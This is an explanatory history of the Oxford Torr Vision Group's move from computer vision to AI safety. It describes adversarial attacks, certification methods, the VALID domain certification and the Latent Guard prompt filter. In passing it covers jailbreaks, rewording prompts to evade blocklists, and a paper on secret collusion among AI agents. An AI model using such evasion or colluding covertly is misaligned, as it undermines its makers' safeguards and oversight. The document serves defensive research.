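# The Torr Vision Group's shift from computer vision to AI safety research

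## What was the Torr Vision Group, and what did it work on before 2022?

The Torr Vision Group is a machine learning research group in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford, led by Philip Torr. For most of its history it worked on computer vision, the study of how machines extract information from images and video. For the last decade or so it has used neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple, connected numerical units that learn the strengths of their connections from examples. Between about 2022 and 2024, much of the group's published work moved to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and to vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text as input.

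The group now describes its field as AI safety and AI for science. It uses "AI safety" to mean work on the safe and reliable deployment of AI, including security, guardrails (checks that block harmful output), red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) and explainability. Its newer papers also cover AI agents and interpretability, the study of how a neural network works internally and why it produces its outputs. AI agents are systems built on an LLM or VLM that take actions, such as operating a computer, as well as answering questions.

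### From Oxford Brookes to Oxford

Torr earned his doctorate at Oxford, spent six years at Microsoft Research in Redmond and Cambridge, and then became a professor at Oxford Brookes University, where the group began in 2005. EXPO21XX's *Oxford Brookes University*, a profile from that period, puts the group's size at 15 to 18 people. The group moved to the University of Oxford in 2013 and now has 25 to 30 members, according to the university's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning* page. The Royal Society's *Professor Philip Torr FREng FRS* says Torr established the group in 2013, probably counting from the move.

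The group kept one statement of purpose word for word after the move. It said the group would work on the mathematics behind computer vision and AI, and keep that work "relevant to the needs of society". In the Brookes years, the work was often for the entertainment industry. The group worked with Sony on the EyeToy, a camera that let PlayStation owners control games by moving, and with Sharp on material for 3D displays. The motion-capture company Vicon licensed some of its work. The group also worked on medical image analysis and surveillance.

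Much of the group's research was on segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image with the kind of thing it belongs to, such as road or sky. Neural networks were good at recognising objects but poor at tracing their outlines. In *Conditional Random Fields as Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zheng, Jayasumana and colleagues (2015) combined a neural network with a conditional random field, an older statistical model that favours giving nearby, similar-looking pixels the same label. They rewrote this model's calculations as network layers so that both parts could be trained together, and got top results on a standard benchmark, Pascal VOC 2012.

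Tracking means following an object through a video. Earlier trackers learned what the object looked like from the video as it played. *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues, 2016) instead used a network trained in advance to compare images. *SiamMask* (2022) explains that this network processes both a small crop of the target and a larger crop of the scene, and the object is located where the two results match best. The 2016 tracker ran faster than real time.

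In 3D reconstruction, the group built a system that let several people scan parts of a building at once and combined their scans into a single model. It could reconstruct a whole house in under half an hour on consumer hardware. ELLIS Oxford, the university's unit in a European network of AI researchers, lists this project and describes a particular emphasis on moving cameras, such as those on drones, smart glasses and robots.

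### Attacking the group's own kind of network

By 2017, researchers knew that neural networks were easy to fool, which is a problem if a vehicle steers by camera. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are disturbed, whether by chance or by an attacker. Most of the early research on both used networks that give one label to a whole image. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) examined segmentation models instead. The paper appeared in 2018 at CVPR, one of the main vision conferences.

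They attacked eight network designs on two datasets, one of internet photographs and one of road scenes filmed from cars. The basic attack works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then shifts the value by a fixed amount in that direction. Stronger versions repeat this in small steps. Even the weakest setting, a shift of a quarter of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255, reduced every model's score by at least 9%. A shift that small usually disappears when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers.

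PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean images but was less robust than Deeplab v2, which processes each image at several sizes. Size in memory was a poor predictor of robustness, and on road scenes a 1.5-megabyte network was about as robust as one 341 times larger. Arnab and colleagues concluded that networks for safety-critical uses should be tested for robustness separately from accuracy, and recommended networks like Deeplab v2 for the time being.

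The more lasting lesson was that defences should be tested against attacks designed to get around them. Under a strong attack, Deeplab v2 scored 15.5 out of 100 on the usual measure, the overlap between predicted and true regions. Recompressing each attacked image as a JPEG before segmenting it, which takes little computation, raised the score to 47.7, but the score fell to 19.7 when the attack took the recompression into account. The researchers invoked Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

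They treated the group's own 2015 segmentation method the same way. It seemed to resist simple attacks because its predictions were so confident that the attacks had almost no error signal to follow. Attacks computed on the same network without the random field fooled it, and attacks that aimed at a specific wrong label worked about equally well with or without the random field.

The 2017 ranking of networks may not have held up. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) combined new attacks with the strongest existing ones and found most of the leading robust segmentation models far more sensitive than earlier reports had suggested. They tested later models, but weak attacks are at least as likely to have overstated robustness in the 2017 comparison.

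### Proving that no attack exists

From 2017, Torr took part in work on certification, usually called verification, with M. Pawan Kumar of Oxford and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. Certification aims to prove mathematically that a model's behaviour stays within a stated bound for every input in a stated set. Such a proof can rule out adversarial examples in that set, which a failed search for them cannot do. Because the work was collaborative, only part of it can be credited to the Torr Vision Group.

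In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) asked how existing verification methods related to one another and whether a better one was available. They studied networks whose units pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any fixed choice of which units are "on", the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse, but the number of on-off combinations can double with every unit.

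Their toy example shows how to solve this problem. A network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. One unit computes a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), another computes b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and the output is y = −a − b. The goal is to prove that y is always greater than −5. Bounding each unit separately gives a and b a maximum of 4 each, which only shows that y is at least −8. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x₁ + x₂ is positive or zero, then b is zero and y is at least −4. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, then a is zero and y is again at least −4. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

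This procedure, called branch and bound, computes a rough bound for each region, discards any region where the bound settles the question, and splits the rest. Bunel and colleagues showed that earlier verification methods were special cases of it, and used this to choose better ways of splitting and bounding. Their main test was to check 188 properties of a network that recommends manoeuvres to keep aircraft from colliding. The best earlier method, Reluplex, settled 79.26% of them within its limit of two hours per property, while theirs settled 98.40% within one hour.

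The networks were small, and according to the paper, such methods were far from scaling to realistic ones. Much of the follow-up work addressed this limit. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to convolutional networks, the standard kind in vision, and repeated the warning about scale. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that runs on graphics processors and computes bounds at least as tight as those of comparable earlier methods. Two more papers on tightening the bounds followed in 2021. The general approach was still in use in 2024, when *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* described a state-of-the-art verifier built on it.

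### Randomised smoothing

Another approach to certification adds random noise to the network's inputs instead of analysing the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, develops the version relevant here. The method makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise comes from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation, or spread, σ. The method then runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The classifier and this voting procedure together form a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier.

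The guarantee comes from asking how much damage an attacker could do by moving the image a distance d. Suppose the top answer wins at least a share p of the noisy copies. When the image moves, the cloud of copies moves with it, and some copies cross into territory where the classifier answers differently. The worst case is a flat boundary lying straight ahead. A boundary that leaves a share p of the cloud on the near side must sit at a distance σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the image, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. After the move, the top answer still wins a share of at least

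Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a share. This stays above one half, and the vote cannot flip, as long as d is smaller than the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. An attacker who moves the image by 0.3 can cut the winning share to about 75% at worst. Moving it by 0.64 can cut the share to 50%, at which point the guarantee no longer holds.

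With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a distance of 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each by about three brightness levels out of 255, so the guarantee is real but modest. It also covers only whether the classifier's prediction stays the same, and that prediction may be wrong. Because p must be estimated by sampling, the certificate also has a small chance of error, typically set at one in a thousand.

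The radius R grows with the noise level σ, but more noise also obscures the image, which lowers p and eventually makes the answer wrong. An image far from any boundary can tolerate more noise than a borderline one. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore searched for the σ that gives each image the largest radius, instead of using the same σ for every image. Torr was a co-author, and the paper appeared at a conference in 2022.

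They acknowledged that the proof above assumes σ stays fixed as the attacker changes the image. If a nearby image gets its own σ, it may also get a different answer, even inside the certified region. To fix this, they store past inputs, answers and certified regions. A new image that falls inside an old region gets the old answer. If it falls outside but its region overlaps one with a different answer, they shrink the new region. A prediction can then depend on which images came earlier, which is odd for a classifier, although no conflict with an earlier answer arose in their experiments.

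On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the basic method classified 40.1% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Choosing σ for each image raised this to 47.8%, and doing so during training as well raised it to 50.4%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the figure rose from 49.0% to 58.4%.

Amazon gave Adel Bibi and Torr a grant for further work on smoothing in its autumn 2021 round, according to the University of Oxford's *Amazon Research Award will support research into certifiably robust and safe deep learning technologies*. All this was still a small part of what the group did. The Torr Vision Group's publication list has 34 papers for 2021. Going by their titles, two are about verification, one compares the robustness of two kinds of vision network, and most of the rest are about images, video and network training.

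### The Turing AI fellowship

In 2021 the Royal Society elected Torr a fellow for contributions to computer vision. That year Torr also won a large grant to study how neural networks fail. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, named Torr one of its first five Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows, which Oxford announced on 30 July.

According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Philip Torr named by UKRI as one of five Turing AI...*, Torr aimed to make deep neural networks "more robust and less vulnerable to adversarial interference". It gives self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis as examples, describes the threat as "malicious agents", and does not mention language models. The government's list of awards, *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, gives the project title as "Robust, Efficient and Trustworthy Learning" and its research areas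 as computer vision, deep learning and robustness.

The University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowships* page lists the UKRI award as £3,063,356. Oxford added £300,000 from a central research fund and £100,000 from Torr's academic division, and the department gave further support. The money was to pay for a new centre of excellence in reliable and robust deep learning. UKRI's *Turing Artificial Intelligence World-Leading Researcher Fellowships* allowed awards to run for up to five years from a start no later than 1 October 2021, long enough to cover the years in which the group's output changed.

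The subject was settled earlier. The deadline for full proposals was 16 February 2021 (UKRI call document, 2021), 21 months before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.

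## When did the group's research change, and who led the new work?

The group's research began turning towards LLMs and VLMs in 2023, and most of the resulting papers came out in 2024. The Torr Vision Group's own publication list, with repeated entries removed, has 32 papers for 2022, 13 for 2023 and 22 for 2024. Going by their titles, they divide like this:

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
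| Safety, security, robustness or interpretability of LLMs, VLMs and image generators | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Abilities and theory of LLMs, and of VLMs built on them | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Attacks, robustness and certification for image models | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy and fairness | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Everything else | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 13 | 22 |

The six robustness papers of 2022 continued the group's older work on adversarial examples and randomised smoothing. Most of the other 26 papers were on computer vision. A few of those used text, for instance to find the object in a photograph that matches a phrase, and several were about generating images, but none was about the safety of such systems.

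In 2023, members of the group were still certifying image classifiers, and they published a paper on predicting how long aircraft engines would last. They also published *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, about the step that cuts text into pieces before an LLM processes it. Torr and two colleagues contributed to the Alan Turing Institute's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on LLMs. The group announced this contribution on its home page on 31 October 2023.

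Of the 22 papers from 2024, 17 concerned LLMs, VLMs or image generators. Only one, on segmenting panoramic images, was conventional computer vision. Publication dates lag behind the research, though. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* counts as a 2024 paper because a conference published it that year, but it had won a workshop prize in December 2023.

### What the list leaves out

The group's own list stops in 2024, and it became much less complete just as its contents changed. *Philip Torr*, an author page on the bibliography site CSAuthors, is a broader record that runs to November 2025, plus a single entry for 2026. It has 52 entries for 2022, 59 for 2023, 111 for 2024 and 102 for 2025. The group's list has 33, 14 and 23 for the first three of those years, including repeats. CSAuthors often counts a preprint and its published version separately, but that explains only a small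 part of the gap.

Many of the missing papers are about vision. The CSAuthors page has roughly 25 entries on vision or 3D modelling in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The 2025 entries include MOSEv2, a dataset for following objects through cluttered video, and Stable Virtual Camera, which generates new views of a scene. So vision became a smaller part of Torr's output but didn't disappear. The group's 2024 list is misleading because it includes only one vision paper.

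The two records also differ on safety, but in the other direction. Papers of the kind in the table's first row make up 12 of the 22 on the group's list for 2024, but only a little over 20 of roughly 100 distinct titles on the CSAuthors page that year, and about 30 of roughly 100 in 2025. These counts are rough because a title does not always show what a paper is for. Much of the remainder is about making LLMs reason better, building AI agents and using them in science. Neither record has a paper on LLM safety in 2022.

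The list is also incomplete, most likely because some members added their papers and others didn't. Three researchers account for 20 of its 22 papers for 2024: Jindong Gu is an author of twelve, Fazl Barez of five and Adel Bibi of three. Bibi's three all have the same first author, the doctoral student Aleksandar Petrov. But the *Bibi, Adel* page of ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, has 14 papers from 2024 by Bibi and Torr together, not counting workshop papers. The eleven missing from the list include work on continual learning (updating a model as new data arrives) and on how much training data VLMs need.

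Torr's full record also includes work that people elsewhere may have led. For example, dblp's BibTeX records list Bernard Ghanem of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), in Saudi Arabia, as the last author of a 2024 paper on training a VLM with synthetic images, and the last place usually goes to the senior researcher. A vision or safety paper with Torr's name on it therefore doesn't prove that the group itself was working on that subject.

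Records for 2026 are patchy. The CSAuthors page lists one paper, on detecting camouflaged objects. The ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, has an author page also named *Philip Torr*, with eight papers for 2026. Most are about AI agents, scientific reasoning and methods of training LLMs. The closest to safety are one on detecting false statements in a model's output and one on keeping estimates of uncertainty valid when a model's settings change. The archive would not contain vision papers, so it can't show whether the group stopped publishing them.

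### The members who changed subject

Bibi is the clearest case of an existing group member who moved to LLMs. He came from KAUST, where he belonged to Ghanem's Image and Video Understanding Lab, according to KAUST's *Adel Bibi*. His papers from 2015 and 2016 are mostly about tracking objects in video, and by 2020 several were about making networks robust. He joined Torr's group on 15 October 2020, according to his website, *Adel Bibi*, and the University of Oxford's *Adel Bibi* also gives October 2020.

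At Oxford he first worked mainly on certification and robustness. Five of his six 2022 papers in the ML Anthology index are on those subjects, including the paper on choosing a noise level for each image. His first paper on language models in the index is the 2023 one on tokenizers, written with Petrov, Torr and Emanuele La Malfa. Most of his other work that year was still on robustness and continual learning. In 2025, six of his nine non-workshop papers have language models, foundation models or AI agents in their titles.

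A talk he gave in Abu Dhabi in April 2024 shows how he connected the two. The abstract, in MBZUAI's *AI Safety Research* (2024), starts with certification against worst-case attackers, then covers the alignment of LLMs, the theoretical limits of steering them with prompts, and fairness between languages. Almost all the work it describes after certification was from the previous year or so.

Bibi became a senior researcher in March 2023. He now says he leads a group in Oxford that works on the safety of large vision and language models and on updating them efficiently. The group overlaps with Torr's, since two of the three doctoral students Bibi names, Joseph Rance and Yupeng Chen, are also on the Torr group's list of students. The university's page on Bibi still lists his interests as computer vision, machine learning and optimisation.

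Several doctoral students made a similar move. Petrov studied aerospace engineering at Delft, worked at a startup building autonomous aircraft and took a master's in robotics in Zürich. According to *Aleksandar Petrov*, a profile from Reuben College, Petrov's Oxford college, Petrov's interest in how to certify that autonomous systems are safe began before Oxford. Petrov later applied this question to a different kind of machine. In 2023 Petrov was first author of the tokenizer paper and a paper on certifying ensembles, which combine several classifiers. Three papers on what prompts can and cannot make a model do followed in 2024.

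Francisco Eiras moved to safety research more slowly. Eiras was first author of a 2022 paper that extended smoothing certificates to regions stretched further in some directions than in others. In 2024 Eiras was still certifying networks that solve physics equations and published a paper on image segmentation, but also led work on the risks of letting customers retrain commercial LLMs. That work appeared first at a workshop and then, under a new title, at a main conference in 2025. In 2023 Cornelius Emde worked on certifying that an attacker could not badly distort a classifier's confidence, and in 2024 on certifying that an LLM keeps to its intended subject.

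Christian Schroeder de Witt came to LLM safety from multi-agent learning, in which several programs learn to act together or against one another. Schroeder de Witt did a doctorate in the group, co-authored a 2021 paper on training such programs, and later worked with Torr and Bibi on hard-to-detect attacks on decision-making systems. According to dblp, Schroeder de Witt was the last author of *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* in February 2024. Its first author, Sumeet Motwani, is now a doctoral student in Torr's group.

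### The newcomers

Gu and Barez were already working on AI safety when they joined the group. All twelve papers in the table's first row for 2024 are theirs, seven from Gu and five from Barez. Bibi has none there, partly because the list has gaps, as Bibi's first workshop papers on LLM safety also date from 2024. Even so, Gu and Barez started earlier than Bibi and published more on the subject in 2023 and 2024.

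Gu finished a doctorate under Volker Tresp at the University of Munich in 2022 and joined the group as a postdoc in 2023, according to *Jindong Gu*, a speaker biography from UCSP, a university in Peru. In 2022 he had already published SegPGD with Tresp, Torr and Hengshuang Zhao. SegPGD is an attack on segmentation models, the kind of network that Arnab and colleagues had attacked in 2017. His work then shifted to VLMs and image generators, a fairly short step given his background. All seven of his safety papers on the 2024 list involve images, either as the means of attack or as the model's output.

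Barez had the least to do with vision. A version of his website, *Fazl Barez*, with news up to December 2023 describes a doctorate in AI "with focus on safety and interpretability". Before Oxford, he worked on interpretability at Amazon and on safe recommender systems at Huawei. He was also a fellow at the think tank RAND and co-director of Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. His first papers with Torr date from 2023. One, on fairness in AI, was for a Stanford conference on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival).

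On the same page, Barez describes himself as a research fellow in the group, "where I lead the safety research". That probably fits its work on language models better than its safety research as a whole, since Gu had more safety papers on the list. Four of Barez's five are about interpretability, and the fifth tests how easily an attacker can corrupt an LLM by planting bad examples in its training data.

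Gu and Barez also brought collaborators. Tresp, Gu's former supervisor, co-authored four of Gu's twelve papers from 2024. Only one of the twelve safety papers has a first author listed on the Torr Vision Group's people page as a current student, graduate, associate or former member. That author, Anjun Hu, is a current doctoral student who studied whether attacks on one widely used VLM also work on systems built from it. The page may omit visiting and master's students, but much of the early safety work seems to have involved people whom Gu and Barez supervised or worked with elsewhere, while the group's regular doctoral students were slower to take up safety research.

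### Who is still there

As of December 2026, the group's people page lists four senior researchers, nine research fellows, 21 graduate students and seven associate members. It lists Barez as both a former member and an associate, with the title "Collaborating Research Scientist", and Schroeder de Witt as both a graduate and an associate, with the title "Collaborating PI" (principal investigator, the head of a research project or lab). Petrov, Eiras and Emde have all graduated. According to Bibi, Petrov went to Google DeepMind and Eiras to the company DynamoAI. Alasdair Paren, a postdoc who worked on several of the LLM papers, left for Chalmers University in Sweden.

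Barez stayed in the same department at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez*, he now leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab, which works on interpretability, removing dangerous abilities from models and detecting deception, among other subjects. The lab lists Robert Trager as a second principal investigator, along with two research fellows and four graduate students. None of those four is on the Torr group's list of students. The interpretability work that Barez brought to the Torr group is now based in this separate lab, though he still publishes with his old colleagues. A 2026 paper on monitoring language models for unsafe behaviour has Torr, Bibi and Barez among its authors.

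Gu's position is less clear. The University of Oxford's *Jindong Gu* describes him as a senior researcher and member of Torr Vision who works part-time at Google. The UCSP biography lists Google first, as his employer, and Oxford second. It says he worked on the Gemini Safety team at Google DeepMind before moving to one that works on the reliability of AI agents. He was still writing with Torr in 2025, on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and on misleading groups of agents. Gu is not an author of any of Torr's eight 2026 papers in the ACL Anthology.

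Bibi is therefore the strongest link between the group's older robustness work and its current safety work. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers secure major international funding for AI safety and cybersecurity* reports that he, Torr and Puneet Dokania will recruit more postdocs to work on trustworthy AI. The change is harder to undo because it doesn't depend on Gu and Barez alone.

Postdocs usually leave after a few years, so the departures alone don't show that the group is losing interest. Their successors' work is better evidence. Jialin Yu joined after a postdoc at University College London from 2023 to 2025, and describes the new job in *Postdoc_oxford* as working with Torr "on AI safety and LLM agents". By December 2026 Yu, too, was a former postdoc and an associate member. Thomas Lamb, a current student, was an intern with the group from July 2022 to January 2023 and worked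 on training a small network to copy a larger one faithfully. Lamb now lists AI safety and robustness as interests and works on getting LLMs to express their uncertainty.

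## What has the group's safety research found, and what did it take from vision?

### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

The group's work on certification is its most deliberate attempt to apply an idea from computer vision to language models. A company that builds a health chatbot on a general-purpose LLM wants it to discuss only health. Training the LLM to refuse other requests helps, but users can often get round a refusal by rewording the request or adding odd strings of characters. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) looked for a mathematical guarantee that would hold even against attacks nobody has invented yet.

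The researchers put an upper limit on the probability that the system gives a particular off-topic response, y, such as a plan for committing tax fraud. The system has a certificate for y if its probability of producing y is at most some small number ε, whatever prompt the user writes. To certify a whole subject area, they take the largest ε over a set of forbidden responses. Nobody can list every forbidden response, so they use a finite sample of off-topic text.

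Their method, VALID, needs two models. L is the capable LLM. G, the "guide", is a much smaller language model that they train from scratch, using only text on the permitted subject. L receives the prompt and proposes a response N tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The system accepts the response only if

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ k × N,

where L(y | x) is the probability that L gives the response after that prompt, G(y) is the probability that G gives it with no prompt, and k sets how strict the test is. After a rejection L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

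On-topic text is fairly probable under both models, while off-topic text is improbable under G, which was trained on nothing like it. Suppose L gives every token of two responses a probability of 0.1, and G gives each token 0.05 in the on-topic response and 0.01 in the off-topic one. The ratio of L's probability to G's is then 2 per token for the on-topic response and 10 for the off-topic one. With k = 2, the test allows a ratio of up to 4 per token, so it accepts the on-topic response and rejects the other.

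The guarantee works because G never receives the prompt, so an attacker can influence only L. If a prompt raises L(y | x) above 2^(kN) × G(y), the test rejects y every time. Below that level y can pass, but L will seldom propose it. For the whole system, M, this gives

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

for every possible prompt. If the off-topic response in the example is ten tokens long and T is 1, the bound is 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁴.

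This is a different kind of promise from the radius that randomised smoothing puts around an image:

| | Randomised smoothing | Domain certification |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | Move one given image by less than the radius R | Write any prompt |
| What the guarantee covers | The classifier's answer to that image stays the same | A given response has at most a stated probability |
| Where it comes from | Random noise added to the input | A small model that never receives the prompt |
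| What it leaves open | Larger changes, and answers that were wrong to begin with | The combined probability of many bad responses, and wrong answers on the permitted subject |

Certifying a radius around an input suits images better than text. One changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two prompts with no words in common can mean the same thing. Some earlier work on LLMs stayed closer to the image approach and certified against a few word substitutions in a given input, but jailbreaks can involve larger changes.

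Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, L was Llama-3-8B, with eight billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and G had 184 million. When they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples, 95% of the off-topic samples in each of the three areas had a bound below one in ten billion. The certificate for a whole subject is weaker because it depends on the worst response in the sample. On medical questions, a bound of one in 100,000 meant wrongly rejecting about 15% of on-topic samples.

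Tighter bounds make the system block more correct answers. The unprotected LLM scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical questions. When Emde and colleagues counted only the correct answers that the system would also let through, the score was 66.7% at a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. They estimate that a service handling ten requests a second would need a bound of about 10⁻⁹ to keep forbidden responses to one a year. This estimate is optimistic because the bound applies to each response separately. A million wordings of the same bad advice, each with a probability of one in a billion, could have a combined probability of one in a thousand.

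The guide also causes mistakes because it doesn't take the prompt into account. A tax chatbot can sensibly answer "Once a year" to a question about filing returns, but the system might also accept that answer to "How often should I shower?" G is also too weak to tell many sentences from similar ones with the opposite meaning, so VALID can keep a medical chatbot on the subject of medicine but can't ensure that its advice is sound.

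Emde and colleagues took their aim from the group's certification of image classifiers but adapted their method, an acceptance test, from 2023 work by Vyas and colleagues on stopping models from reproducing copyrighted material. Bibi and Torr worked on both the classifier certification and the research with Emde.

### Filtering prompts for image generators

Image generators can also produce images their makers don't want. In early 2024, Midjourney tried to prevent this by blocking prompts that contained listed words, but users could get around the block by rephrasing. DALL-E 3 screened prompts with LLMs, which took more computing power. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) also uses a blacklist, but tries to match meanings instead of exact words.

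An image generator's text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Liu and colleagues trained a small layer on top of the encoder, which they left unchanged. The layer takes a prompt and a blacklisted concept, gives more weight to the words in the prompt that relate to the concept, and produces one vector for the prompt and one for the concept. If the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, the filter blocks the prompt before the generator runs.

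Liu and colleagues trained the layer by contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching items together and pushes others apart. An LLM wrote unsafe prompts about each concept, then rewrote them with the concept removed, so that "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". These pairs help the layer learn which part of a sentence carries the concept. The resulting dataset, CoPro, has 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts. They trained on 578 of the concepts and kept 145 to test whether the filter could handle new blacklist entries without retraining. Other tests replaced the concept with a synonym, or with disguised text that the encoder treats as equivalent.

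They reported that the filter caught prompts that didn't use the blacklist's exact wording, as well as some of the disguised prompts. But the disguised prompts targeted the generator's encoder, not the filter, so they were an easier test than the one Arnab and colleagues called for in 2017, in which the attacker knows about the defence. An LLM wrote both the training prompts and the CoPro test prompts, and real users may write differently. The filter checks only the prompt, not the finished picture, and a generator with a different encoder needs a newly trained layer.

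Latent Guard now looks like an early step. By 2025, members of the group were screening prompts using the internal workings of LLMs with up to 30 billion parameters. Latent Guard is also less closely linked to vision than its subject suggests. The paper appeared at ECCV, a vision conference, but the filter handles only text. It uses contrastive learning, which the group had applied to segmentation in 2021, but so had plenty of other vision researchers, and little else in the method resembles the group's earlier work.

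The group's research on attacking VLMs is much more closely linked to its vision work. Members found that altered images can mislead these models, as well as AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The attacks apply the earlier idea of adversarial examples to a new kind of model. In 2017 a successful attack made a model mislabel a road, whereas an agent that misreads its screen may mishandle somebody's files or accounts.

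### What a prompt can and cannot change

Petrov's work on prompting began with the more basic question of how far anyone can change an LLM's behaviour without changing the model itself. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied prefix-tuning, which leaves the model's parameters fixed and trains a few extra vectors placed before the user's text at every layer. An ordinary written prompt is a weaker form of prefix, so it can't do anything that a trained prefix can't.

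LLMs mostly use a network design called the transformer, whose central operation is attention. At each position in the text, an attention layer takes a weighted average of information from the tokens. The weight that position i gives to token j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ),

where sᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant token j is to position i, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Adding one prefix vector, at position 0, puts one more term in the denominator:

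A′ᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢ₀) + Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)] = Aᵢⱼ × (1 − A′ᵢ₀).

A prefix shrinks every original attention weight by the same factor. If a position gave three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which are still in the ratio 6:3:1. Petrov and colleagues give the example that if "tomato" attends most to "salad" among the original tokens, no prefix can change that.

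The layer's output changes in an equally limited way. If tᵢ is the original output at position i, the new output is

t′ᵢ = A′ᵢ₀ × v₀ + (1 − A′ᵢ₀) × tᵢ.

Here v₀ is a vector that depends only on the prefix, so the prefix adds a bias in a fixed direction, and the user's text affects only its strength. A longer prefix allows more directions, though the prefixes made little use of them in the models that Petrov and colleagues examined. The result holds within a single layer. The shifted output can change attention in the next layer, but less freely than retraining the model could.

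They tested the consequences on very small transformers. One learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of sequences right. Retraining the whole model to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while training only a prefix gave 0%. A second model learned to sort up, sort down, add one to every digit and add two. With no instruction it picked among these tasks roughly at random, but a suitable prefix brought accuracy on any chosen task to at least 90%. In a larger model with the same training, a prefix could combine two known skills, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. On an unfamiliar task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, a prefix reached only 1%.

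The prefix might have failed because it had too few trainable values. To rule this out, Petrov and colleagues tried LoRA, a method that makes small, structured changes to a model's parameters, on a four-layer model. With LoRA, the model scored 92% on the counting task, while with a prefix that had the same number of trainable values it scored 0%. They concluded that prompts and prefixes mostly bring out skills that a model already has. If so, a successful jailbreak is evidence that safety training hid a harmful skill rather than removing it. They noted that these were toy problems and that large models might behave differently.

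Four months later, the same three researchers published a result that sounds like the opposite. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a single attention head (one unit of an attention layer) can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, to any accuracy, given the right prefix. The head's parameters stay the same for every function.

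The construction works like a lookup table with blending. Each prefix vector stores a location on the sphere and the target function's value there. An input attends most to the prefix vectors with the nearest locations, so the output is an average of the values stored nearby. More prefix vectors make the table finer. The construction needs T + 2 layers to handle sequences of T tokens.

Both results hold because they concern attention between different tokens. The 2023 paper shows that a prefix can't rearrange the attention between the user's tokens. The universal head relies instead on attention from those tokens to the prefix. Its parameters switch off attention between the user's tokens, so its output comes entirely from the bias that had seemed so restrictive. In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov describes searching for a proof that prompting has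 hard limits and writes that "I would eventually prove myself wrong".

The proof's construction is far from practical. Petrov and colleagues chose the head's parameters by hand and thought it unlikely that ordinary training would produce them. The prefixes may also have to be extremely long. For an allowed error of ε and a sphere of dimension m, the sufficient length grows as (1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²). In the smallest case the theorem covers, m = 8, halving the error multiplies that length by about 10¹¹⁴. This is only an upper limit, so much shorter prefixes might be enough.

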